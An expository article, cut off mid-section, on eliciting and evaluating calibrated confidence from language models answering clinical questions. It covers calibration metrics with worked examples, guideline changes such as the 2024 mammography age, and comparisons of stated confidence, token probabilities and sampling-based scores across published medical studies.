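# Training language models to state calibrated confidence in clinical answers, and keeping it calibrated as medicine changes

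## What calibrated confidence means for a medical answer

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to answer whatever a user types in. Many people already ask such programs medical questions. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite figures that over 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health and that 45% of more than 1,000 surveyed physicians use OpenEvidence for clinical queries. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. One remedy is to have the model give each answer a confidence, which is its estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that the answer is correct. Confidence that the model writes in the reply, as a number or in words, is called stated confidence (many papers call it verbalized confidence).

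A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches the model's accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Developers can train a model towards this, but its training text ends at a knowledge cutoff, while patients, hospital practice and guidelines keep changing. A model that is well calibrated one year may not be the next.

### A question whose answer moved

At what age should a woman at average risk of breast cancer start having mammograms? The usual reference in the United States is the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel of 16 volunteer experts. Most private insurers must cover services the panel grades A or B free of charge. Its *Screening for Breast Cancer* (Siu, 2016) recommended a mammogram every two years from age 50 to 74 and an individual decision for women in their 40s. In April 2024, its *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024)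 lowered the starting age to 40.

Suppose a model's training text ends in 2022, so it includes the old recommendation but not the new one. The model will probably answer "50", and nothing in that text gives it a reason to state low confidence. How confident should it say it is?

The right confidence for an answer depends on what counts as correct. If the reference is the Task Force's current advice, "40, every two years" should get a confidence near 1 and "50" one near 0. The 2024 advice still stood in October 2026, when a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *Pink ribbons won’t keep mammograms free. Here's what will* (2026), listed the screening it recommends among the services that insurers must cover. The Task Force met again that November. *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (AcademyHealth, 2026) lists draft recommendations from that meeting on cervical cancer, alcohol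 use and perinatal depression, but none on breast screening.

If the reference is looser, such as "what American medical bodies advise", the question has no single right answer. *Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females* (2026), a guidance statement from the American College of Physicians, advises clinicians to discuss the choice with women aged 40 to 49 and to screen women aged 50 to 74 every two years. The same day, the American College of Radiology urged women to have a mammogram every year from age 40 in *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines Are a Step Backward* (2026). Nobody can score a confidence figure against conflicting advice, so evaluators have to specify the reference and its date before a test starts.

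A model's confidence that its answer is correct is different from the certainty of the medical evidence, and a reply that confuses the two will mislead readers. The USPSTF concludes "with moderate certainty" that mammography screening for women from 40 to 74 has a moderate net benefit. That phrase grades the evidence about mammography. A model could justifiably be 98% confident that the panel recommends starting at 40, even though the panel is only moderately certain that women benefit.

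### Three meanings of "uncertain"

A low number beside an answer can come from quite different troubles, and each calls for a different response.

The model may lack knowledge. A model whose training text ends in 2022 is in this position on the mammogram question: the answer exists and anyone can look it up. Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine*, use the standard term, epistemic uncertainty, for this lack of knowledge. They set it against aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the events themselves, such as whether a cancer spreads or when multiple sclerosis flares up. Better training or a search of current guidelines can reduce the epistemic part. Neither will tell a doctor which patient relapses. (A model can still be confident and right about a random event, provided that its answer is a rate: "about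 one patient in five relapses" is either a correct statement or an incorrect one.)

The question may also leave out something about the patient. The USPSTF recommendation does not apply to women with a BRCA1 or BRCA2 variant, an inherited change that brings a high risk of breast cancer, or to women who had high-dose chest radiation when young. If the question gives only an age, the model cannot determine whether the standard advice fits, however much medicine its training text contained, so it should request the missing details.

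Finally, medicine may have no settled answer to a question. The USPSTF finds the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against breast screening in women of 75 and over. No randomized trial included them, modelling suggests a benefit, and a study that imitated a trial with observational data found none for ages 75 to 84. The evidence for women in their 40s was also unsettled, though less so. In the trial data in Siu, screening 10,000 women in their 40s over ten years avoided 3 deaths, with a confidence interval from 0 to 9, compared with 21 for women in their 60s. Reasonable people can interpret those figures differently, and medical societies evidently do. The correct answer to such a question is that the matter is open, and a model can give that answer with high confidence.

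There is some evidence that the last two cases behave differently. HealthBench, published by OpenAI, is a collection of health conversations in which physicians judge whether a model's reply meets a given criterion. In a subset of 8,526 cases, separate groups of physicians had tagged each conversation by its source of uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement between graders by 2.55, while genuine medical ambiguity barely changed them (a ratio of 1.01). However, the missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The graders were also judging replies, not deciding on treatment, so they may have agreed only that a cautious reply suits an open question. Still, the finding is a reason not to put both kinds of case under one "uncertain" label.

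In the same data, the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the full set of 29,511 cases. This affects every metric below, because each requires answers to be marked correct or incorrect. When that mark rests on one doctor's opinion, part of the measured error comes from the marking rather than from the model.

### Scoring confidence

The vocabulary comes largely from clinical prediction models, statistical tools that estimate a patient's risk of some event. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) defines calibration as agreement between the estimated risks and the observed proportions of events. For a language model, the event is that its answer is correct. Here $c_i$ is the confidence attached to answer $i$, and the outcome $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

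Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the typical gap. Sort the $N$ answers into groups of similar confidence, take the difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and average those differences with each group weighted by its size $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

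$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the reported probability is the true one. This makes it useful as a training reward.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), also known as the c-statistic. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

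$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{correct}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{correct}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

At 0.5 the confidence is no better than a coin toss for telling right from wrong, and at 1 it separates them perfectly.

A hypothetical model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence in 60 answers, of which 45 are correct, and 60% confidence in the other 40, of which 24 are correct. Accuracy is 75% among the 90% answers, a gap of 0.15, and 60% among the 60% answers, which leaves no gap. ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. For the Brier score, the 45 correct answers at 90% add 0.01 each and the 15 wrong ones add 0.81 each; at 60%, the 24 correct answers add 0.16 each and the 16 wrong ones add 0.36 each. The total is 22.2, and dividing by 100 gives 0.222. AUROC compares each of the 69 correct answers with each of the 31 wrong ones, for 2,139 pairs. The correct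 answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 16 = 720 pairs, and 1,059 pairs are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or about 0.58.

A model that gives 69% confidence to every answer and is right 69 times in 100 is perfectly calibrated. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.214, both better than the two-level model's. But its AUROC is 0.5 because every answer gets the same confidence, so a doctor can't use that number to decide which answers to check.

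| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, 90% and 60% | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| Always 69% | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| Two levels, with the 90% lowered to 75% | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |

In the last row, lowering 90% to 75% removes the overconfidence (the usual fault in language models) and gives the best Brier score of the three, but it doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stays the same. A doctor with time to check 40 answers would pick the 40 at 60% and find 16 of the 31 errors. Choosing 40 at random would find about 12, so an AUROC of 0.58 helps the doctor find only about four more errors.

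ECE can understate miscalibration because opposite errors can cancel within a group. If a model's confidence is 10 points too high on drug doses and 10 points too low on imaging, a group with equal numbers of both will show no gap. ECE can also overstate miscalibration when samples are small. In a group of 40 answers at 60% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap of about 6 points on average, by chance. As a rule of thumb, Van Calster and colleagues recommend testing a prediction model on at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome category. In the worked example, that category is wrong answers, and there are 31 of them, so a real test at that accuracy would need over three times as many questions.

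AUROC also depends on the questions. Van Calster and colleagues point out that discrimination tends to fall when the patients in a sample are more alike, because their estimated risks are also more alike. The same should hold for questions of similar difficulty, so AUROC values from different question sets are hard to compare.

### What can change over time

All of these figures describe one set of questions at one time. Temporal shift is any change over time in the data a model receives, compared with its training data. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* defines it formally as a difference between training and use in the joint probability distribution of inputs $x$ and outputs $y$. Since $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, the change can be in the mix of cases, $P(x)$, in the relation between a case and its correct answer, $P(y \mid x)$, or in both.

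Researchers call a change in patient mix covariate shift. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations on documenting medical data, gives the example of a clinic that sees more elderly patients as people live longer. The effect on calibration depends on how the model assigns confidence. Suppose the harder questions in the worked example, those with 60% accuracy, grow from 40 in 100 to 80 in 100. Overall accuracy drops to 63%, so the model that always outputs 69% is now 6 points too high. The corrected two-level model, which outputs 75% or 60%, stays calibrated, but only if accuracy within each group doesn't change. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* argues against assuming this, because an unmeasured factor can alter both the patients and the way their characteristics relate to the outcome.

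Outcome rates can also change. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which the rate of hospital-acquired acute kidney injury among patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals fell from 7.7% to 6.2% between 2003 and 2012. Models built on the 2003 patients increasingly overestimated the risk. A language model that quotes the older rate will overestimate it too.

Changes in recording practice are easier to overlook because the patients may be no different. In another example from *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a hospital replaces paper notes with electronic records, so the same illness reaches the model as a different text. Sometimes the model receives less information. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of an updated screening procedure that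 provides fewer of the laboratory values on which a model relies.

Concept shift is a change in the correct answer to the same question, as happened with the mammogram recommendation. (The broader term "concept drift" covers any change in how inputs relate to outcomes, such as the pandemic's effect on models of hospital occupancy.) Reuters Health's *Pendulum swings further away from aspirin for CVD primary prevention* (2022) reports another example. That year the Task Force downgraded low-dose aspirin for preventing a first heart attack or stroke from a service doctors should offer to an individual decision for higher-risk adults aged 40 to 59, and advised against starting it at 60 or older. The European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline advised doctors to consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer, and the 2025 edition removed that advice. The American Cancer Society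 issued new prostate screening advice on November 12, 2026, according to HealthDay's *Guidelines Updated for Prostate Cancer Screening* (2026). This advice almost certainly postdates the training text of every model in use that month.

Concept shift is particularly damaging to confidence estimates because it makes previously correct answers wrong. Suppose new guidelines overturn 6 of the two-level model's 45 correct answers at 90%. Although the model is unchanged, accuracy in that group falls from 75% to 65%, ECE rises from 0.09 to 0.15, the Brier score worsens to 0.270, and AUROC falls to 0.53. The outdated answers are in the high-confidence group, which a busy reader is least likely to check. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), the source of the urology example, warns that an overconfident rationale can hide outdated advice behind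 evidence that was valid under the earlier standard. Supplying the new guideline may not be enough, since Zeng, Zhan and colleagues found in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) that models recognise a revision more often than they fully incorporate it.

### The tests a finished system must pass

A model must be calibrated to current medicine. On recent clinical questions, scored against a named and dated reference, its stated confidence should match its accuracy, both overall and within the specialties and patient groups it will serve. A good overall figure can mean little, because a model that always states 69% confidence will achieve one if 69% of its answers are correct, even though its confidence doesn't help a reader tell which answers those are.

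The model must also be calibrated on questions that postdate its training. Questions whose answers have changed should be scored separately, because they may be so few that an average over the whole set would hide poor calibration on them. Van Calster and colleagues call a single validation study "only a snapshot" and report that calibration is typically more vulnerable to time and place than discrimination is. Their evidence concerns risk models. For language models, the worked example suggests that calibration and discrimination fail together when the overturned answers are the confident ones, though this is a calculation and not an empirical finding. No published study appears to train a model to state its confidence in clinical answers and then test that confidence on later-dated questions, so any claim about how a model would do on this test has to combine separate lines of evidence.

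Stated confidence must also be useful to the clinician. It has to discriminate to some degree between right and wrong answers, but a good AUROC doesn't show how clinicians will use the numbers. They may ignore them or rely on them too much. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, could lead a clinician to stop reading after seeing a well-founded 90%. Researchers can test usefulness directly by giving clinicians the same answers with and without the confidence shown, then counting how many wrong answers they catch and how many right ones they reject.

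## Getting a confidence score from a model and checking it

All of those tests need a confidence score, which a model doesn't supply by default. Developers can get one without further training by asking the model for a number, reading the probabilities it computes while writing, or having it answer the same question several times and checking how much the answers agree.

### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to tell the model to follow its answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot and adds only a few words to the output. In a two-step version, the user first gets an answer, then sends the model the question and that answer in a second request and asks for a rating. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) used the two-step version in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, with a scale from 0 ("definitely uncertain")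 to 100 ("definitely certain").

Asking a model to rate its confidence out of 100 is not the same as asking for a probability. A score of 50 could mean an even chance of being correct or "fairly sure", but researchers still divide it by 100 and compare the result with accuracy. Asking for the percentage chance that the answer is correct would suit this comparison better.

The bigger problem is that the model generates its confidence score the same way it generates other text, and nothing ensures that the score matches its chance of being right. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) asked nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The models' stated scores clustered above 80 and fell on multiples of 5. The researchers suspect that the models imitate how people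 write about confidence, which often involves using numbers figuratively.

A single confidence score for a long answer covers many claims. If a treatment plan names the right drug at the wrong dose, nobody can tell which part a score of 85% refers to. Asking for a separate score for each claim would fix this but take more requests, and each score would still have the same weakness as a score for a short answer.

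### Reading token probabilities

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, then picks one. In a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, so the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway.

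The obstacle to using a model's probabilities is getting access to them. Anyone who runs an open model, whose weights are free to download, can read them directly, but the provider of a closed model decides whether to make them available. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini in 2024 for this reason, and Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, could not get the probabilities for GPT-5.

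A longer answer has many tokens, and someone has to decide how to combine them. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $L$ tokens to a question $x$ is a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, gets $0.98^{200}$, or about 0.02, whether it is right or wrong. The average stays at 0.98 whatever the length, but it can hide low probabilities on the few tokens that matter. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrote the wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", in five tokens. The first token, "Ant", had a low probability, but the other four were highly probable once it was in place, so the average came to 0.754.

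The probability of an answer also depends on its wording. If a model is equally likely to write "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", neither phrase can have a probability above 50%, even if the model would never give any other diagnosis.

### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

Sampling avoids the wording problem. The developer asks the model the same question repeatedly, with its temperature (the randomness setting) above zero, and counts how often each answer appears.

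Suppose a model answers a question about chest pain ten times. It writes "pulmonary embolism" four times, "PE" twice, "blood clot in the lung" once, "pneumonia" twice and "pericarditis" once. The most common answer appears 4 times out of 10 if we count exact wording. It appears 7 times if we group answers by meaning, which gives an agreement score of 0.7.

Semantic entropy takes the other groups into account as well. If $p_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$, then

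$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The result is 0 when all samples fall into one group, and it grows as they spread out. In the example it is 0.80; without the grouping it would be 1.47. Entropy is not a probability, so it needs rescaling before anyone can test its calibration. For multiple-choice questions, *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) divides the entropy by its largest possible value and subtracts the result from 1. With five options, the ten answers above would score 0.50. The same samples thus give a confidence of 0.7 or 0.5 depending on the formula, and neither is guaranteed to be calibrated.

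The computation required grows with the number of samples, and the medical studies below drew 10 to 20 per question. For free-text answers, a second model or a person must also judge which ones mean the same thing. Counting how often answers agree works through any API, but Ren and colleagues class semantic entropy as needing access to the model's internals because the version they use also relies on token probabilities.

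Agreement measures how steadily a model gives an answer, which can be mere habit. Ren and colleagues describe a patient with only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model that has seen far more text about flu may answer "flu" nearly every time. (A model that learned the 2016 mammogram advice could repeat "50" just as steadily.)

Long answers are hard to compare because two treatment plans rarely match in every detail. A strict judge puts each plan in its own group and finds no agreement, while a lenient judge groups them together and can miss a tenfold difference in dose. Splitting the replies into claims and comparing those avoids both problems but requires many more judgements. The medical studies below mark only a chosen option or a short diagnosis, and none checks the correctness of a long reply claim by claim.

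### How the scores do on medical questions

Asking a model how confident it is gives poor results, at least for older models. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama and Qwen. It used 655 licensing questions from five specialties, each worded three ways, for a total of 1,965. The models had to divide 100 points of confidence among four options.

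GPT-4o's average confidence was 64.4% when its answers were right and 59.0% when they were wrong. The widest gap between the two averages was 5.9 points, for Llama-3-70B, which is too small to help a clinician much. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, GPT-4o's figures imply an AUROC of about 0.60.

Weaker models tended to report more confidence. Qwen2-7B got 46% of the questions right and averaged about 76% confidence. GPT-4o was underconfident, with 74% accuracy and 63% confidence. The prompt may partly explain GPT-4o's underconfidence, since dividing points among four options lowers the top score. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a single number on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, its confidence averaged 91% and it got 78% right. The questions were also different, so we can't attribute the whole change to the prompt, but a calibration figure clearly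 applies to a model and a prompt together.

Bentegeac and colleagues made the most direct comparison of stated confidence and token probability, because they took both from the same replies. Token probability was better at separating correct from incorrect answers in all nine models. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 (GPT-3.5) to 0.87 (GPT-4o), while that of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 (Phi-3-Mini) to 0.70 (GPT-4o).

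By their reported error rates, about 11 of every 100 GPT-4o answers were wrong. A reader who used the best cut-off on token probability would check 28 answers and find between 9 and 10 of the errors. With the best cut-off on the model's stated confidence, the reader would check 38 and find 8. The researchers chose both cut-offs using the same questions they tested them on, so results on new questions would probably be a little worse.

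Calibration improved much less, with GPT-4o's Brier score at 0.09 for token probabilities and 0.10 for stated numbers. The token probabilities bunched near the top of the scale, and the best cut-off for GPT-4o rounded to 100%. Token probabilities are good for ranking answers, but they should be recalibrated before doctors see them as percentages. They are also less useful where the model is weaker. On questions from mainland China, the AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

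Newer models give better confidence scores. Boie and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, the same Indian exam collection, and asked six models for their confidence using the two-step method.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
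| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, so a model that does well on exam questions isn't necessarily well calibrated. Calibration varied more by specialty than by model. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.041 for skin diseases and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Screening advice, such as when to have a mammogram, would normally count as preventive medicine, so calibration was worst in an area where guidelines change.

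With 100 questions per specialty and 90% accuracy, however, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.05 by chance, depending on how many groups its scores are sorted into. The result for skin diseases may therefore be due to chance rather than miscalibration, and the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is not meaningful. Boie and colleagues also interpret an ECE of 0.10 as at least one confidently wrong answer in ten, which is correct only if the whole gap between confidence and accuracy comes from overconfidence. They don't report an AUROC, so we can't tell from their study whether GPT-5's confidence scores would help a doctor find its errors.

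Testoni and Calixto (2025) made the widest comparison for open models in *Mind the Gap*, testing ten models, from Llama-3.2-3B to DeepSeek-R1-70B, on 1,810 questions from eleven specialties. Semantic entropy over ten samples did best overall, and most methods that need only one answer did badly on both discrimination and calibration. They say in the appendix that they left out asking the model for a number, but they report results for it in the main text, so their findings on that method deserve less weight. Earlier work they cite, on older models, also found that agreement between samples was the strongest signal.

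Semantic entropy was easier to compute in this study than usual. Each reply had to pick one of four options, and Testoni and Calixto grouped the samples by option, so they didn't have to judge whether replies meant the same thing. In a run at temperature 1, AUROC ranged from 0.67 for Mistral-7B to 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1-70B, and ECE ranged from 0.03 to 0.12.

Higher accuracy did not come with better discrimination between right and wrong answers here. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 42% of the questions correctly in that run, but its AUROC was 0.87. GPT-4.1, which Testoni and Calixto tested separately, was right about 90% of the time in the six common specialties, but its AUROC was about 0.75 in four of them. A likely reason is that a strong model gets the easy questions right and makes its remaining errors consistently, so sampling can't expose them.

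The reported calibration figures for GPT-4.1 look wrong. In speech-language pathology, the model was right 31% of the time and its AUROC was 0.50, yet the reported average of its ECE and Brier score is 0.016. A Brier score that low would require confidence scores that separate right from wrong answers almost perfectly, and an AUROC of 0.50 means they did so no better than chance.

Medical fine-tuning did not reliably help either. On questions about procedures and operations, the hardest type overall, the biomedical model Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate but had the worst calibration and discrimination.

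Testoni and Calixto also tested conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to set a threshold, then returns every option that passes it. The aim is for the returned options to include the right answer 90% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-70B exceeded that target, at 93.8%, with an average of 1.18 options per question. Llama-3.1-70B reached only 85.5%, because it rarely offered a second option. A short list of diagnoses is a natural format for doctors, but the guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and this assumption becomes less reliable as medicine changes.

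Han and colleagues tested the newest models in this group, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 94 multiple-choice ultrasound cases with images, and included GPT-4o for comparison. Each model answered every case 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers also calculated a combined score for each option by multiplying the share of answers in which the model chose it by the average confidence stated in those answers. If a model chose option A in 12 of 20 answers with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 0.6 × 80, or 48.

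| Model | AUROC, one stated number | AUROC, agreement of 20 | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The combined score was the only one that beat chance for all four models. With 94 cases, the margins are wide (0.67 to 0.87 for GPT-5's combined score), so the combined score's lead over plain agreement could be luck. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, one stated number did at least as well as 20 samples. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, but its first stated number was almost useless. The combined score also had the lowest ECE for GPT-5 (0.098) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.192), as expected, since multiplying two fractions lowers the result and these models tend to be overconfident.

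These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the studies covers the newer models their developers have since released. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is a reason to expect better confidence scores from them, but Gemini 3 Pro shows that a more capable model does not always give more useful scores.

### When information is missing

Most of the questions so far came with enough information and a correct option. Patients often provide neither.

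Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B with two ways of creating uncertainty. They first added warnings to the question, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence barely changed, with GPT-4o going from 91% without a warning to 90% with the strongest one. The questions were still complete and accuracy hardly moved, so a well-calibrated model should have kept its confidence where it was, although the researchers treat this result as a failure to recognise uncertainty.

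Their other test is more informative. They removed the correct option and put "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" in its place.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Mean stated confidence | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 87% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | 99.8% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 69% | 19% |
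| LLaMA-3-8B | 16% | 97% | 83% |

GPT-5 picked a wrong option more often than GPT-4o, but its average confidence dropped from 81% on the intact questions to 69% on the altered ones, and it made far fewer errors at high confidence. Ranking the models by refusals alone would put GPT-5 below GPT-4o without showing these differences in confidence. The figures for LLaMA-3-8B differ slightly between two of the paper's tables, but not enough to change the overall findings.

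The design is flawed because it removed only the right option and left all the information needed to answer the question. "Insufficient information" was therefore not really true, and a model that recalled the missing answer might have had good reason to avoid that option. "None of the above" would have been a fairer replacement.

The same test shows that token probabilities can reveal uncertainty when the stated confidence does not. LLaMA-3-8B stated 97% confidence on average, but its chosen option had a mean probability of 28%, barely above the 25% for a random pick among four. For Mistral-7B the figures were 99.8% and 66%. GPT-4o showed no such gap, with token probabilities averaging 88% and stated confidence averaging 86%.

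*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions that look familiar but have unfamiliar answers. In one, a patient on blood thinners has symptoms that suggest a brain bleed but, according to the text, has no brain. Just over half include the option to seek more information.

Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best models tested, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, scored 52% and 48%. All the leading models gave the same answer across 15 runs more often than their accuracy justified. Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on 9 and consistently wrong on 8.

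Kim and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could and created variation by changing the patient's age by up to ten days. This change is so small that their agreement scores are probably higher than ordinary sampling would give. They also wrote the questions to trip models up, so the results are a guide to unusual cases rather than typical clinic patients.

In a consultation, information arrives gradually, and a good confidence score should rise with it. Ren and colleagues built a test for this from 171 synthetic patients, 231 doctor-patient dialogues and 181 exam cases with the answer options removed. They gave the model each case in six steps, from a single sentence or exchange up to the full record, and asked for a diagnosis at every step. They then computed 27 confidence scores for Llama-3.1, but only 11 for GPT-4.1 because they couldn't access its internals.

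Accuracy rose almost linearly as the models received more information. Their stated confidence tracked accuracy well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 for Llama-3.1 and 0.98 to 0.99 for GPT-4.1. Scores based on tokens or agreement were erratic. For example, the correlation between token entropy and accuracy for Llama-3.1 was 0.91 on the exam cases and 0.14 on the synthetic patients.

A high correlation here is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is based on six points, one per step, and a model that was always 30 percentage points too confident could still score a perfect 1. On the exam cases, asking the model for its confidence also did badly at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, and agreement between samples did best. The stated confidence seems to reflect how much the model has been told better than whether a particular diagnosis is right.

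Ren and colleagues therefore propose MedConf, which checks the information explicitly. The model makes a diagnosis, and a search of medical texts retrieves 15 passages about that disease. The model uses these to list the expected symptoms and how important each one is. It marks each symptom as supported by, contradicted by or missing from what the patient has said before stating its confidence. In their example of suspected appendicitis, the patient's fever fits, but decisive symptoms are missing, so the confidence score is 30.

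On the synthetic patients, with Llama-3.1, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods. That average includes methods close to chance, so MedConf's lead over the best method must be smaller. The list of missing symptoms may be more useful than the score, because the doctor can use it to decide what to ask next.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. It is unclear from the medical evidence how this affects their confidence. A model's confidence might become more accurate if it checks its own work, or a long chain of plausible steps might raise its confidence without improving the answer.

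Ren and colleagues asked two models for a confidence score on three sets of cases, either directly or after reasoning. Reasoning first made confidence follow accuracy more closely in one of the six combinations of model and case set, made no difference in one, and weakened the link in four. The largest drop was for Llama-3.1 on the dialogues, from 0.90 to 0.60.

Comparisons between models also give mixed results. Testoni and Calixto found that DeepSeek-R1-70B was the best-calibrated model in about half of the specialties. In pediatrics, however, it was more accurate than Llama-3.1-70B (about 89% against 85%) but worse calibrated. Showing that extra reasoning inflates confidence would require varying the length of one model's reasoning on the same questions, and none of these studies did that.

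The length of a model's reasoning is a useful signal of whether its answer is correct. In DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B, longer chains went with more wrong answers, presumably because hard questions cause both. Testoni and Calixto counted the tokens in each chain, the questions the model posed to itself and the occurrences of the word "Wait". They fitted a simple regression to these counts on 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Using only one answer per question, the regression performed almost as well as semantic entropy, though it helped little with s1.1-32B in the less common specialties. The method requires fitting the regression's four parameters but no training of the language model.

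### Which signal to use

With a closed model, a sensible start is to ask, in a second request, for the percentage chance that the answer is correct. If the API returns token probabilities and the answer is a choice from a fixed list, those will probably rank answers better, though the evidence for closed models doesn't go beyond GPT-4o. Where errors could have serious consequences, it is worth trying a score that combines several samples, like that of Han and colleagues. In their data, the models' consistency hardly changed between 5 and 20 answers, so five is a reasonable number to start with. Given the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the developer should compare the combined score with the single stated percentage on local questions before paying for the extra samples.

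With an open model, token probabilities need no extra computation and should be the default for short answers. If the model reasons first, the calculation should cover only the final answer, since Testoni and Calixto found in preliminary tests that including the reasoning made the scores less reliable. When time allows, it is better to sample ten answers and compute their semantic entropy. The confidence that small open models state, such as Mistral-7B's 99.8%, should not be trusted.

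No method here has been shown to work for long free-text answers. The most defensible approach is to pick out the few claims that would change what happens to the patient, such as the diagnosis, the drug and the dose, and turn each into a short question. The developer can then sample answers to each question, group them by meaning, and run a MedConf-style check for missing information. This approach combines findings from short answers and has not been tested on a full treatment plan.

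## How clinical prediction models lose calibration over time

Doctors used clinical prediction models long before chatbots, and researchers have followed some of these risk calculators for ten years or more. The follow-up studies are medicine's longest record of what happens to predicted probabilities when nobody updates the model. In the longest of them, the models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but the risks they predicted moved steadily further from the rates observed in patients.

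### Why the ranking can survive

Many risk models are logistic regressions, which add up weighted patient characteristics and convert the total into a probability $p_i$:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \alpha + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \beta_k x_{ik}$$

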